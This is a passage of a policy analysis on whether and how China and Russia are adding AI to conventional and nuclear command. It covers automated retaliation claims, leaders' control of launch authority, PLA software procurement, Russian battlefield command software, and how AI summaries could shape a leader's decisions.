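Mikhail Khodorkovsky, a prominent exiled opponent of Putin and founder of the Dossier Center, reports a more alarming claim about the software in *Could a machine give Russia’s nuclear launch order?* (2026). According to one of Perimeter's developers, modernisation has made it possible to launch without the final human decision once someone has activated the system in the relevant mode. The developer may know the system well, but this is one person's account of what it could do, and it doesn't show that there is a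 standing order to use that capability. Records of building supplies cannot show whether a person or a program gives the launch order, because a bunker needs the same concrete either way.

Even if the claim is true, the system would not need modern AI, since fixed rules would be enough to check for explosions and a lost connection. Ryabikhin mentions unconfirmed information that Perimeter's central component runs on AI software, but says that most of what people believe about the system comes from rumour. Russian officers use the term AI loosely, so the software could be old technology even if the information is accurate. Bendett only makes a forecast, and Schwartz and Horowitz present an automated Russian launch as a possibility, not as something Moscow has announced.

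A machine-learning system might distinguish an earthquake from a nuclear explosion better than a fixed threshold does. It would be less useful for deciding whether leaders who had stopped communicating were dead, because it would have no past cases to learn from. It would also be harder to check in advance than a short list of rules.

Chinese proposals for AI in nuclear forces concentrate on tasks other than automatic retaliation. In the material that Su and Yuan translated, the item closest to Perimeter is a more autonomous missile launcher, which could move and hide by itself without controlling when it fires. The strategic case for automatic retaliation could still appeal to Beijing, because China plans to absorb an attack and concentrates nuclear authority in one man, so it has reason to fear a strike on its leadership. A leader who distrusts his generals might also prefer a machine to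 a reserve crew with the power to launch. However, China accepted human control in its 2024 agreement with the United States, and an automatic system that no one in the Party could stop would conflict with the Party's insistence on absolute control of its army.

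## The argument that leaders will keep the decision to themselves

An automatic launch system would take the launch decision away from the leader who switched it on. Some analysts think no leader would accept this, or even let software strongly influence a nuclear decision. According to the Nautilus Institute's *NC3 Decision Making*, practically every nuclear-armed state appears to reserve the authority to order nuclear use for its head of state. Leaders who have worked for decades to reach that position have little reason to share this authority with a program or the engineers who wrote it.

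Singer (2026) argues that leaders will keep the decision to use nuclear weapons to themselves in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, an essay for the online magazine AI Frontiers. Some of his reasons are technical, such as the risk of false data from an opponent and the lack of past nuclear wars to learn from. But he relies most on political reasons, because technology may improve and governments can change or ignore laws. He points out that nobody expects a president to let AI choose a Supreme Court justice, and that politicians are usually confident in their own judgement. He thinks authoritarian leaders are even less willing to hand over important decisions. On this view, Xi and Biden found it easy to agree in 2024 on human control of nuclear use because neither would have considered anything else.

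Armed forces also have less use for AI in nuclear war than in conventional war. In the first four weeks of the 2026 war with Iran, American forces struck more than 10,000 targets, and AI helped them track the many moving objects on the battlefield. Nuclear plans mostly cover large targets that officers chose in advance. Mobile missile launchers are an exception, since an attacker would have to find them first. Singer adds that a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the PLA found no projects for nuclear decisions. This is only modest evidence, because the PLA would probably not publish a request for its most secret nuclear software.

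### The chairman and the missile force

In China, the argument rests on what the Party calls the chairman responsibility system, which puts the chairman of the Central Military Commission in charge of all the commission's work. The state constitution has included it since 1982, but Xi has spent 13 years turning it into detailed rules. Snape's *PLA Tremors and the Chairman in Charge* reconstructs these rules from Party documents and official press reports. The rules are partly meant to prevent a second centre of power. From 2002 to 2004, Jiang Zemin kept the military chairmanship while Hu Jintao led the Party, so both men could claim to represent the Party's will to the army.

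According to a Chinese journal article cited by Snape, the commission's work rules require the chairman to approve troop operations and senior appointments, and to sign all the commission's official documents. The vice chairmen only assist him, and need his permission to leave Beijing to inspect troops. Xi also abolished the powerful general departments whose heads used to sit on the commission, which gave him more direct control over the forces. In January 2026, when the defence ministry announced the investigations of Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, a *PLA Daily* editorial accused them of "seriously trampling on" the system. Whether or not the accusation was true, a leadership that treats weakening the chairman's role as a grave offence is unlikely to give part of that role to a machine.

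The missile force is under even closer control. Cunningham (2019), in *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Systems of the People's Republic of China*, traces this to regulations from 1967. Since then the commission has commanded the missile force directly, while its orders to the other services pass through regional commands. She writes that the top leaders of the commission and of the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's highest political body, must authorise a higher state of alert and any nuclear use. It is less clear whether Xi could give the order alone. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Whose Finger Is on the Button?* cites a Chinese military text from 2004 which suggests the authority belongs to the commission, or perhaps only to its chair.

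Chinese leaders also controlled the warheads physically. In 2019, according to Cunningham, China still stored the warheads for its land-based missiles apart from the missiles in peacetime, in a central depot inside a mountain in Shaanxi province. Missile units would receive them only after the leadership had raised the alert level. This practice makes the force easier to destroy in a surprise attack, and China could have given it up because it probably had electronic locks on its weapons by then. Cunningham concludes that Chinese leaders put strict control ahead of the weapons' survival. She also found no evidence that they had authorised officers to launch if an attack killed the leadership.

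This strongly supports the political argument, because the leaders accepted a military disadvantage to keep control. But the details are seven years old, and China has since built up the world's fastest-growing arsenal, with about 600 warheads in 2025. Warheads carried on a submarine patrol cannot be kept in mountain storage, and Cunningham did not know whether Chinese submarines would carry nuclear missiles in peacetime.

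### The president and the three briefcases

Russia also reserves the decision for one person, the president, but he needs other people to carry it out. The constitution makes him commander-in-chief, and the *Fundamentals* published by the Russian Ministry of Foreign Affairs give him the decision on nuclear use. The *Fundamentals* also list centralised command over nuclear use as a principle, including for weapons stationed outside Russia.

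The Russian president's briefcase terminal, the Cheget, links him to the defence minister, the chief of the General Staff and the wider nuclear command network. Lewis and Tertrais (2019), in *The Finger on the Button*, write that the Chegets are neither necessary nor sufficient for a launch. The General Staff holds the launch codes and sends the order to the forces, where at least two officers must act together. Lewis and Tertrais stress that in most nuclear-armed states the leader has the authority to order a launch, but people much further down the chain of command have the ability to carry it out.

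Accounts differ on whether the other two men with briefcases could stop a launch. Ryabikhin reported that missile command posts need codes from two of the three, while the magazine Russian Life (2025) says both of the others must confirm the president's order. Korda (2020), in *What do Putin’s constitutional changes mean for Russian nuclear launch authority?*, thinks their terminals more likely just pass on the order, because neither the constitution nor military doctrine gives those officials a say in the decision. Lewis and Tertrais leave the question open. They also ask whether Dmitry Medvedev, president from 2008 to 2012, could have used nuclear weapons without the approval of Putin, then his prime minister. If he could not, Putin's personal power counted for more than the written rules.

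Either way, the system protects the president's authority by dividing the ability to launch among several people, so that none of them can launch alone. A program that could launch by itself would hold all of that ability. A leader who fears a coup or an unauthorised launch has good reason to reject such a program.

### Chinese confidence in stability

Many Chinese analysts also have relatively little trust in AI in nuclear command, Yuan finds, because they worry about opaque software, rushed decisions and corrupted data. Yuan finds that they want human intervention to remain central, and reports some consensus among Chinese experts that no nuclear-armed state has clearly shown an intention to apply AI to its nuclear weapons.

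These experts are generally confident that overall strategic stability can hold. One reason is that current uses of AI are limited and tentative. Another is that nuclear powers protect their ability to retaliate by hardening launch sites, hiding missiles and keeping backup systems, which reduces the pressure to fire early.

However, the same paper says major nuclear powers are pursuing AI for their command systems because they assume others are doing so. It also reports a Chinese view that AI-driven surveillance could expose mobile and hidden launchers. Confidence in stability therefore depends on AI staying at the edges of nuclear command and on missiles remaining hard to find, and these conditions may not last.

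### Making a decision and shaping it

Even if leaders keep the decision to themselves, AI could change what they decide. A RAND researcher quoted by the World Economic Forum (2018) warned that new AI capabilities might convince people they would lose if they hesitated, giving them "itchier trigger fingers". War would then become more likely even with humans nominally in control. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the London defence think tank RUSI, similarly predicts that AI's main nuclear effect will be to change how people think about escalation, risk and bargaining.

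The person who makes a decision chooses and has the authority to choose, but anything that influences what that person believes, which options come to mind or which option seems most natural also shapes the decision.

Suppose country A is fighting a conventional war with country B. One of A's warning radars failed after B bombed the air base beside it. Two of B's missile submarines have left port on schedule. B has moved its bombers to civilian airfields, and its foreign minister has asked for a phone call.

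Suppose two programs summarize the same events for A's leader. According to the first summary, B has disabled a warning radar, sent missile submarines to sea and dispersed its bombers, which is consistent with preparing for a first strike. Its first option is a full nuclear alert. According to the second, the bombing of an air base also damaged the radar, the submarines left on schedule and B's foreign minister wants to talk. Its first option is to take the call. Both summaries describe B's actions accurately, but a leader who reads only the first won't know about the schedule or the call.

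The leader might have a firm rule to fire only if an attack is at least 90 per cent certain. Software cannot change that rule without permission. But if a summary raises the leader's estimate from 60 to 95 per cent, the same rule now calls for firing.

Russia's conditions for nuclear use leave room for this kind of influence. Besides a ballistic missile launch, the *Fundamentals* allow a nuclear response to "reliable data" on a massive launch of aircraft, cruise missiles, drones or hypersonic weapons that cross the Russian border. Someone must decide how many drones make a launch massive and whether the data are reliable. If a program merges the radar tracks and estimates the size of the attack, its output determines much of the answer before the president sees it.

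Singer argues that leaders would not blindly follow a machine's advice against their own judgement. He is probably right, but the leader in the example can follow the advice without going against their own judgement, because the summary helped to form it. Singer also notes that leaders tend to fix on the first ideas they hear, and that American officials proposed many of the most dangerous options of the Cuban missile crisis in its early days, then dropped them. He worries that hypersonic weapons leave less time to reconsider, because they can manoeuvre around sensors and come much closer before anyone detects them. The tendency to fix on early ideas would also give extra influence to whatever option a program put first.

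A defender of the political argument can reply that leaders have always depended on other people's summaries. In 1995 Russian sensors detected a single rocket, which turned out to be a Norwegian research flight. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Command and Control*, the command network set off an alert on all three briefcases, and President Boris Yeltsin held an emergency teleconference while he and the others followed the rocket's flight. Yeltsin kept the decision, but even then, long before today's AI, nearly everything he knew about the rocket came through the warning system.

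Human staff already shape leaders' decisions, so AI should be compared with the staff it assists or replaces. Human advisers can be biased too, but when several of them disagree, the leader learns that the facts can be read in more than one way. If they all rely on the same program, that disagreement may disappear. Mennesson and Harjani (2025), in *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability*, add that automation bias could affect officials in a crisis, because machine recommendations look more precise and neutral than human ones. They also doubt how much influence China's nuclear scientists and engineers, who have argued for restraint in the past, still have now that Xi has concentrated power.

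The chairman responsibility system gives information a large role. According to Snape, a 2014 document set up three mechanisms to implement it. Lower bodies must request instructions and report back, inspectors check that they comply, and "information services" supply the chairman with verified, well-selected and useful material. Snape does not say that AI selects any of this material. But a chairman who must approve so much cannot read everything, so whoever or whatever selects the material influences his decisions without taking any of his authority.

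### Rulers who distrust their officers

A second reply is that rulers' determination to keep power to themselves could lead them to rely on machines. Nouwens suggested that if China's leaders doubt the loyalty of PLA officers, they might use AI-enabled command to bypass them. They have reason to doubt officers in the missile force. VOA reported that its commander, Li Yuchao, lost his post and that investigators had reportedly detained him and two of his former deputies in an anti-corruption case. Xi replaced the force's top leadership with men from the navy and air force.

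But a ruler who uses software still depends on other people. Engineers write it, officers supply its data and technicians maintain it, and any of them could be corrupt or disloyal. A general's disobedience may also be easier to notice than a hidden change to a model. Distrust is therefore a weak reason to let a machine make the nuclear decision, since the ruler would be relying on people he might trust even less.

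A leader who wants to keep the decision to himself has good reason to use machines to watch his subordinates. Cunningham reports that by the early 2000s the missile force's automated command system let distant commanders follow launch preparations by live video and send orders past intermediate levels. AI could extend this by checking units' reports against sensor data and alerting the leader to discrepancies. He would gain control over his officers, but he would rely more on software for his view of what was happening.

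### What would separate the two views

Much of the usual evidence fits both views. Whether or not software shaped his choices, a ruler would promise that humans will decide. Mennesson and Harjani also point out that the 2024 agreement does not cover AI elsewhere in nuclear command. The lack of PLA requests for nuclear-decision software is equally inconclusive, because a model bought for conventional intelligence could contribute to a nuclear briefing.

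Exercises with experienced officials would be more informative. Organisers could give every group summaries of the same reports, written by human staff for some groups and by AI for others, and vary which facts came first. If the officials asked for the underlying reports and reached similar decisions in each case, that would support the claim that AI will change little. If their decisions depended on what the summaries put first or left out, keeping formal authority would have protected them much less than the political argument assumes.

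The political argument would also be stronger if the Chinese and Russian leaders received assessments from separate teams, at least one of which worked without AI, and weaker if a single program supplied assessments to the Central Military Commission's operations centre or the Russian General Staff. Outsiders are unlikely to see either arrangement directly. Nouwens suggests watching whether Chinese civilian organisations succeed in adopting AI for decision-making, as an indirect measure of the PLA's likely progress. Their success could show that the technology was ready, but not that Xi relied on it.

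A distrustful ruler's treatment of his officers would provide evidence on the second reply. If he used AI to monitor launch crews and check their reports but still required them to act, he would be using it to protect his control. If he removed the crews, or let software approve a step that once needed an officer's code, it would mean he feared disobedience more than losing control to a machine.

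## What China and Russia have built

Outsiders cannot inspect Xi Jinping's operations centre or the Russian General Staff, but both armed forces leave evidence of the software they want, test and use. An idea for military software may never get beyond a paper, or it may go through a simulation and then a trial with a few units before an army fields it widely. Most of the public evidence about China comes from papers and from requests to companies, and a request may describe software that nobody has written yet. Outsiders know more about which Russian software works, because Russian units use new command software in Ukraine and its engineers discuss it on Telegram.

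### What the PLA asks companies to build

Probasco and colleagues, at CSET, collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. They found the requests with keyword searches and a language model, used a model to translate them, and read many themselves. They also counted requests about robots, virtual-reality equipment or data collection as AI-related, so the total is a poor guide to how many were about command. They did not count requests by task, because many covered several tasks or gave too little detail. The documents are no longer online and the study doesn't identify individual requests, so readers have to rely on the researchers' descriptions.

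Some of the requested software would serve high levels of command by gathering news, social media posts and business data to forecast social unrest, political tensions and natural disasters. One request was for software "predicting the future direction of such events". Another was for several large models that would work together on video, images, speech and text from news and government sources. At least one tool would help the operational-level commanders who run campaigns to plan a response to major international and domestic events. These tools come closest, of all those in the collection, to advising leaders in a political crisis.

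The PLA also asked for tools to coordinate its forces, including a "collaborative tactical cloud" to connect reconnaissance with supporting fire, software to match intelligence from several sources to a target's location, and a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles.

The targeting requests were mostly for ways to find, identify and track targets. A few were for software to assess damage after a strike. Many were for use at sea, including requests for software to recognise submarines from sonar data and to produce three-dimensional images of small underwater objects. This work is conventional, but a sensor that can find an attack submarine may also find one carrying nuclear missiles, which would threaten a country's ability to retaliate, as Shanahan warned.

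The PLA also wanted software to translate foreign broadcasts, recognise the voices of important leaders and write weekly and monthly intelligence reports. It separately requested a library of deepfakes built from material in at least ten languages and a system to detect deepfakes. Detection also matters for the forecasting tools, because they would draw on the internet, where deepfakes circulate.

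Probasco and colleagues think the United States may need new ways of signalling to China if Chinese leaders come to rely on such tools. For example, a government might quietly cancel a bomber exercise to show restraint. The cancellation would get little news coverage, while an angry speech given the same day would get a lot. Software that read mainly news could therefore miss the reassuring signal and register the threatening one.

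Most of the requests had small budgets, and many gave the contractor only three to six months. The researchers infer that the PLA is experimenting and building prototypes, but they don't know which projects produced anything useful. China certainly buys major weapons systems, yet the collection contains no requests for them and no classified documents, so the lack of nuclear projects that Singer cites proves little.

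The PLA probably publishes such specific requests openly because it is looking for new suppliers. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) examines how the PLA draws on civilian AI, and CSET has found that the PLA's suppliers have become more diverse. Many requests still required bidders to have operated for at least three years, which excludes the newest firms.

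### A staff assistant for a landing

China's best-publicised test of a language model in command comes from the National University of Defense Technology. A team led by Bo Huang published the work on 12 March 2026, according to the technology news site CW Pakistan. The team built an assistant into a command information platform that can support a battalion, a unit of several hundred soldiers. The assistant uses language models and live battlefield data to pick out important reports, combine fragments from different sources into an account of what is happening and show the commander what information is still missing.

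Identifying missing information may be the most useful of these functions, because a commander under pressure might not think to ask whether anyone has checked a particular beach or road. *Research on the Automatic Generation of Information Requirements for Emergency Response* (2025), a related paper from the same university and the PLA's Information Support Force Engineering University, uses a large model to work out what decision-makers need to know in an emergency, with an earthquake as its example.

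According to The Defense Post's *China Says AI Outperformed Human Commanders With 90% Accuracy in Simulation*, the university's assistant made decisions 43 per cent faster than experienced commanders in simulated amphibious assaults and identified relevant information with more than 90 per cent accuracy. Speed is only an advantage if the decisions are at least as good, and the accuracy score could mean several things. If only 20 of 200 reports mattered, a program that dismissed all 200 would score 90 per cent while missing everything important. A commander would need to know what share of the important reports the assistant found.

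The comparison also tests the machine against commanders, although its designers want it to work with commanders. A more useful experiment would give some commanders the assistant and others an ordinary staff, then compare the quality of their decisions. It could also include false reports to see whether commanders using the assistant noticed them.

Some coverage exaggerated the project's progress. 1001rss' *China deploys new battlefield AI in command tent. It outsmarts everyone*, a reposted news item, says the military has "reportedly deployed" the assistant, but it describes a simulated assault. The evidence supports only the claim that the assistant succeeded in a simulation.

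Other Chinese projects use AI to run or analyse simulated wars. CASAWI's *World's First AI Military Commander Developed and Confined in a Chinese Lab* describes a virtual commander confined to a laboratory. Planners can use it to test operations around Taiwan or in the South China Sea, but it has no authority over real troops, which only the Central Military Commission may mobilise. *Data Analysis and Performance Evaluation of Simulation Deduction Based on LLMs* (Zhang and Li, 2025) proposes using language models to analyse the results of simulated battles, because people do this slowly and make mistakes. Zhang and Li both work at the AI institute of CETC, the state company that builds command systems.

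If planners simulated a blockade of Taiwan a thousand times and the United States usually backed down, leaders might expect the same in a real crisis, even though the result depended on how the designers had programmed the American side.

### DeepSeek and its rivals

Chinese language models have also reached the PLA through civilian products. In *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, a survey for the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, Saalman (2026) reports that the PLA uses models from the Chinese company DeepSeek for non-combat support. Probasco and colleagues found requests to install DeepSeek models, which show demand but not how any unit used the models.

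Earlier Chinese work relied on American technology. Meta's Llama became a preferred base for Chinese military and security applications, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *PRC's Adaptation of Open-Source LLM for Military and Security Purposes*. Llama and DeepSeek's models have open weights, which means anyone can download the trained models and run them on their own computers. An army can therefore use such a model without the developer knowing, and outsiders cannot learn much about military use from the developer's sales.

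The Chinese company DataExa sells more specialised products. Saalman describes it as a PLA supplier that built an AI war-gaming simulator called AlphaWar. DataExa's customer list, reproduced in China Technosphere's *An Analysis of China's First Military LLM*, includes the Joint Staff Department and the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles. The Rocket Force has both conventional and nuclear missiles and, like any armed service, also buys software for training and office work, so its presence on the list does not show that a language model plays any part in nuclear command.

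News reports about these models can be unreliable. In January 2024 the *South China Morning Post* reported that a PLA laboratory had connected its military AI to two commercial models, Baidu's Ernie Bot and iFlytek's Spark. Baidu's shares fell 11.5 per cent on the next trading day. Pekingnology's *Debunking the SCMP report that shaved 36 bln HKD off Baidu* examined the Chinese journal article behind the story and disputed that it showed any such link. Saalman's survey repeated the newspaper's version two years later, but it relied on the same disputed reading of the article and so is not independent evidence of a link.

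### Which Chinese obstacles have eased

Chinese experts have written frankly about why military AI is difficult. For a 2024 study, CSET read 130 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022, and 59 of them discussed barriers to developing or using the technology. PLA authors wrote 20 of the 59, and defence-industry researchers wrote 16. Because open criticism of the PLA can damage a career, CSET also treated recommendations for future work as signs of present weakness. Most of the authors thought the United States was ahead.

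The models' limited ability is the obstacle that has eased most. The authors described AI that could handle only narrow tasks and struggled with abstract ideas, reasoning and decisions. Today's language models reason about unfamiliar problems far better, and Probasco and colleagues consider China competitive with the United States in developing them. The experts' concern that nobody can fully explain a model's output remains. They also worried that models would fail in unfamiliar conditions or when an enemy supplied misleading inputs, and better reasoning doesn't remove either danger.

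Poor data is harder to fix. Experts at the Dalian Naval Academy complained that some military data existed only on paper, and others said the services had trouble sharing what they collected. The PLA has made some progress. According to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese military unveils new data unit to help naval commanders make decisions*, a naval unit now has "data collectors" who gather information and "data managers" who put it into a standard form. The unit has used its data to assess deployments under different threats and to develop simulations.

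Better record-keeping cannot make up for China's lack of recent combat experience, and several experts thought its exercises were too small and mild to teach a model about real combat. They suggested methods that learn from few examples, ways of building human knowledge into software, and partnerships with commercial firms. Such partnerships are now common, but commercial firms have no Chinese combat data either.

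The authors also complained about poor sensors, fragile communications and weak protection against cyberattack. In 2023 and 2024 the PLA was still asking companies for help with all three. Some requests sought AI that could extract more information from weak sensor signals, so better software may partly compensate for poor equipment. The PLA also sought advanced chips from the American companies Nvidia and AMD, although some experts had urged China to develop its own.

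Inadequate standards and testing may be the most serious obstacle to using AI in nuclear systems. A contract of three to six months is long enough to build a prototype and learn what users dislike about it, but leaves little time to discover rare failures. That may be an acceptable risk for software that summarises news, but in a missile-warning system the rare failures matter most.

### The stalled Russian network

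Russia's work on its automated command and control system (ACCS) began with common standards and a secure operating system, Astra Linux, which the defence ministry adopted for automated command in 2013. These should make it easier to connect software from different developers, but Russia still has no complete system linking the national leadership to front-line units.

CSIS attributes the delay more to organisation than to technology. The ministry relies on Soviet-era institutes that are good at building missiles and other hardware but less suited to modern software. Developers learn what users need partly through paper questionnaires and often begin work with incomplete information. Several bodies collect and own data without clear responsibility for it, so their records are inconsistent or duplicated. A better algorithm would not solve these problems because it would still depend on the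 same incomplete data.

Russia has already failed once to build the tactical part of the network. The Unified Tactical-Level Control System was supposed to give units a live picture of the battlefield through secure radios and onboard computers. Forces reportedly used it in the Kavkaz 2016 exercise, and production had begun by 2018. But according to reports from the field, its data links were unreliable, units connected to it inconsistently, and it had little resistance to jamming. Use in an exercise and a production order are therefore weak evidence that a command system will work in war.

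In August 2025, Defence Minister Andrei Belousov announced a successor called Svod. Developers had been working on it since 2024, and the ministry planned field trials that autumn, followed by mass production. It isn't clear whether Svod is new or a reworked version of earlier projects. CSIS suggests judging it by results, such as faster decisions and better coordination between units, rather than further announcements.

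### Software that works in Ukraine

Russia has had more success with smaller programs for particular jobs. A Russian drone commander quoted by CSIS said that unmanned aircraft carry out up to 80 per cent of fire missions in Ukraine, and that Russian forces hit about 300 targets a day. Crews at first used civilian software, including the hiking app AlpineQuest for maps and the gaming service Discord for drone video. In early 2025 someone circulated a version of AlpineQuest with spyware that sent out users' locations and files. By then, volunteers had begun writing Russian replacements, which the armed forces later adopted.

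The most important of these is Glaz/Groza, which connects drone crews to artillery. A drone operator marks a target with the crosshair in the Glaz app. Glaz works out the coordinates and sends them to Groza, which runs on a laptop or tablet. Groza uses stored firing tables to calculate how to aim the gun, and an officer passes the instructions to the gun crew. After the first shell lands, the operator marks the point of impact and Groza calculates a correction. The process used to take hours and now takes minutes. Developers appear to have produced the software in 2023, and by August 2025 it was in fairly wide use.

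Little of this process requires AI. A person finds the target, and the software mostly does geometric calculations and sends messages. Much of the time saved comes from replacing manual map work and voice reports. Anyone who claims that AI has made command dramatically faster should therefore separate what a model contributed from what ordinary software and a good connection would have achieved.

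Russia uses AI to recognise objects in images and other sensor data. Its defence companies, military organisations and universities can train neural networks with a free, shared set of tools called Platform-GNS. In 2025 the armed forces began collecting drone footage in a structured database, which commanders use to evaluate their pilots and developers use to train new models. But Russian military scholars admitted in early 2025 that their forces were one and a half to two years behind Ukraine in automated tactical command.

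### Vision ahead of language

Russian specialists rate computer vision and related sensor processing at levels 6 to 9 on the technology readiness scale, a nine-level scale NASA devised to describe how close a technology is to practical use. They rate language processing at levels 1 to 3, where researchers have established the basic principles and at most shown in an experiment that the idea can work. Level 6 requires a working prototype in realistic conditions, and level 7 requires one in the setting where people will use it. At level 8 the finished system has passed its tests, and at level 9 it has proved itself in real operations.

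A rating applies only to a particular use. A program that reliably recognises tanks in drone video might reach level 9 for that task, but it would start much lower for recognising missile launches from satellite data. The ratings also don't measure whether commanders use the technology wisely.

CSIS attributes the weakness in language processing to the difficulty of capturing meaning and intent in Russian military texts and to the lack of certified tools for secure networks. Better general-purpose models may quickly overcome the difficulty with meaning and intent, but certification depends on what the defence ministry decides to trust with secret documents.

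Russia is likely to get much of the military AI it needs from abroad. CSIS reports that Russian developers adapt foreign open-weight models for military use, including France's Mistral, China's Qwen, America's Llama and the image-recognition model YOLO. CSIS's detailed evidence on language models comes mainly from the civilian job market in mid-2025, when more than a third of AI vacancies mentioned systems that search a set of documents before answering. CSIS expects the armed forces to adopt similar tools, along with Russian models such as GigaChat and YandexGPT. It found no public evidence of formal partnerships between the big Russian technology companies and the defence ministry. The evidence that Russia depends on foreign models is therefore stronger for developers than for military headquarters.

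Running a foreign model on Russian computers prevents its developer from switching it off, but the Russian user may know little about how the developer trained it or what errors and biases it contains. If Chinese and Russian headquarters adapted the same model, they might make similar mistakes about American intentions.

AI could influence a leader through image recognition, which can change the number of tanks, ships or missiles in a report, or through language models, which can change the explanation of why they are there. On present evidence, AI is more likely to influence a Russian president through sensor data than through written assessments. In China, where researchers and suppliers are already applying language models to staff work, it could influence leaders through both.

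China may also have a better foundation for adding AI to its headquarters. Kania describes the PLA as poised to use advanced and highly resilient command information systems. But Chinese systems have not been tested in a war like the one that exposed the failure of Russia's tactical network.

The table lists the main conventional systems and the furthest stage that the evidence supports.

| System | Level of command | Function | Stage | Source |
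|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese event-forecasting software | Strategic and operational | Monitors world events and predicts trends | Requested in 2023–24 | Probasco and colleagues |
| Chinese coordination software | Operational and tactical | Connects reconnaissance, fire and unmanned aircraft | Requested in 2023–24 | Probasco and colleagues |
| Chinese virtual commander | Campaign | Tests plans in simulated wars | Laboratory simulation | CASAWI |
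| CETC analysis tool | Planning staff | Evaluates simulated battles | Paper | Zhang and Li |
| National University of Defense Technology assistant | Battalion | Selects reports and identifies missing information | Simulation | CW Pakistan, The Defense Post |
| DeepSeek models in the PLA | Support services | Non-combat support | In use | Saalman |
| ACCS | All levels | Connects sensors, headquarters and weapons | Incomplete | CSIS |
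| Unified Tactical-Level Control System | Tactical | Gives units a shared live picture | Produced, but failed in the field | CSIS |
| Svod | Tactical | Gives units a shared live picture | Trials planned for autumn 2025 | CSIS |
| Glaz/Groza | Drone and artillery units | Turns drone sightings into firing instructions | Fielded | CSIS |

### What is in the nuclear forces

There is much less evidence about AI in nuclear forces. Saalman's survey is the fullest recent account for China, and combines official documents with technical, media and industry reports. Under a heading about AI, its summary says that China "has integrated" precision guidance and manoeuvrability into the DF-26 missile and hypersonic glide vehicles. The detailed chapter is more cautious. It says that AI could improve the guidance of China's missiles, that pattern recognition would help the DF-26 hit moving ships, and that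 two bombers "may have some level of AI inclusion". The chapter is therefore better evidence of plausible uses than of installed systems.

Even proof that a missile's guidance uses AI would not show that AI influences the decision to fire it. Better guidance might still affect a crisis indirectly if an opponent feared that more accurate missiles could destroy its forces in a first strike.

The evidence for AI in Chinese satellites is firmer. In April 2022 China equipped its Jilin-1 commercial observation satellite with AI that reportedly identified small objects with 95 per cent precision. The following month a Chinese satellite using AI tracked the American aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman*. In 2024 details emerged of a satellite's radar images of the American naval base at Norfolk. The satellite probably belongs to a group of five with onboard AI processors. These satellites could help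 China find conventional targets quickly. Their images might also reach leaders in a nuclear crisis, although Saalman gives no example.

Work on AI for missile warning has reached the research stage. China's Air Force Early Warning Academy has reportedly studied how AI could predict the course of hypersonic glide vehicles. Predicting where such a weapon would land could help leaders judge whether it threatened their nuclear forces. Saalman also lists a 2020 military contract for an AI "early warning platform" designed to detect cyberattacks, not missiles.

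The Chinese Academy of Engineering Physics, which develops China's nuclear weapons, has published AI research on materials and on the debris clouds formed by very fast collisions. This research could help scientists study weapons, but it has no obvious connection to decisions about using them. Much of the other published Chinese work on AI and nuclear technology concerns power stations.

Saalman's account of the command system, which relies on a 2024 report for the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute, suggests a less obvious way for AI to enter it. According to the report, nuclear orders would bypass the joint commands that run conventional operations, as Cunningham also expects, but joint theatre command posts would collect, analyse and distribute information from China's new warning sensors. If that is right, software bought for a conventional headquarters could process nuclear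 warning data without handling launch orders.

No comparable recent survey covers Russia. The most specific Russian project is still the neural network for forecasting how long missile-system components will last. Claims about modern software in Perimeter remain unconfirmed. There is no publicly confirmed case of either country using AI to assess a nuclear warning or recommend a nuclear response.

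### From conventional to nuclear command

Some software built for conventional forces will probably reach nuclear decision-makers, because the Central Military Commission and the Russian General Staff direct both conventional and nuclear forces and may use the same intelligence for both. A search limited to programmes with "nuclear" in their names could miss this software.

It is much harder to infer that either country will put AI into missile warning or launch procedures. Glaz/Groza improved because Russian crews used it constantly and could see where each shell landed, but nuclear forces get no such feedback. A mistake in artillery software may waste a shell, and crews can report it the same day. Russia's habit of trying software in combat and then spreading what works is therefore a poor guide to how it would change its nuclear command.

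Procurement records could help show whether the AI used by conventional forces is also used in nuclear command. A contract award and a record that the buyer later accepted the software would be stronger evidence than a request. The record would need to name the user and the task. One that named only the "Rocket Force" could refer to a training college, whereas a contract to sort missile-warning data at a particular command centre would be direct evidence that the software had a nuclear role.

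Training courses may be easier to find. Russian troops learn to use Glaz/Groza at the Mikhailovskaya artillery academy and at the Arkhangel school, which runs a ten-day programme. A missile academy course on using AI assessments of an attack would suggest that the software had moved beyond research. A course on rejecting faulty assessments would also show that instructors expected officers to receive AI assessments on duty.

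Technical papers would be more useful if they reported tests on real sensor records, including how many launches the software missed and how many harmless events it mistook for attacks. Overall accuracy would be even less informative here than in the landing test, because real attacks are so rare.

Reports of military exercises could show whether AI output reaches the highest levels of command. The strongest evidence would be a report that the Central Military Commission's operations centre or the Russian General Staff had used a model's assessment in an exercise that escalated from conventional fighting to a nuclear threat. Either government might stage such an exercise to impress its opponents, so analysts would also want evidence of the same system in contracts or training records.

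## Whether AI gives leaders more time to decide or less

There is no public example of AI assessing a nuclear warning in China or Russia, so arguments about its effect on a leader's decision time rest mostly on reasoning about how it might work. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues, 2023), a study by the American research organisation CNA for the US State Department, lists the ways AI could raise or lower nuclear risk. The researchers used English, Russian and Chinese sources and imagined the nuclear forces the United States, Russia and China might have in about 2035. Experts then discussed at two workshops how those forces would interact in a crisis or war.

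| Effect on nuclear risk | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Higher | Unreliable software; unexpected interactions between programs; poor training data; tools that don't suit the task; enemy interference; too much or too little trust; unskilled use; loss of human skills; less time to decide; misjudging the military balance |
| Lower | Safer and more secure weapons; forces and networks that survive attack; more time to decide; help with ending a crisis |
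| Either | Maintenance; better conventional forces; better nuclear forces; analysis and decision support; air and missile defence |

The list includes both more time to decide and less. McDonnell and colleagues don't draw a conclusion about the overall effect, because it would depend on what each country built and how well it worked.

### Minutes gained and minutes lost

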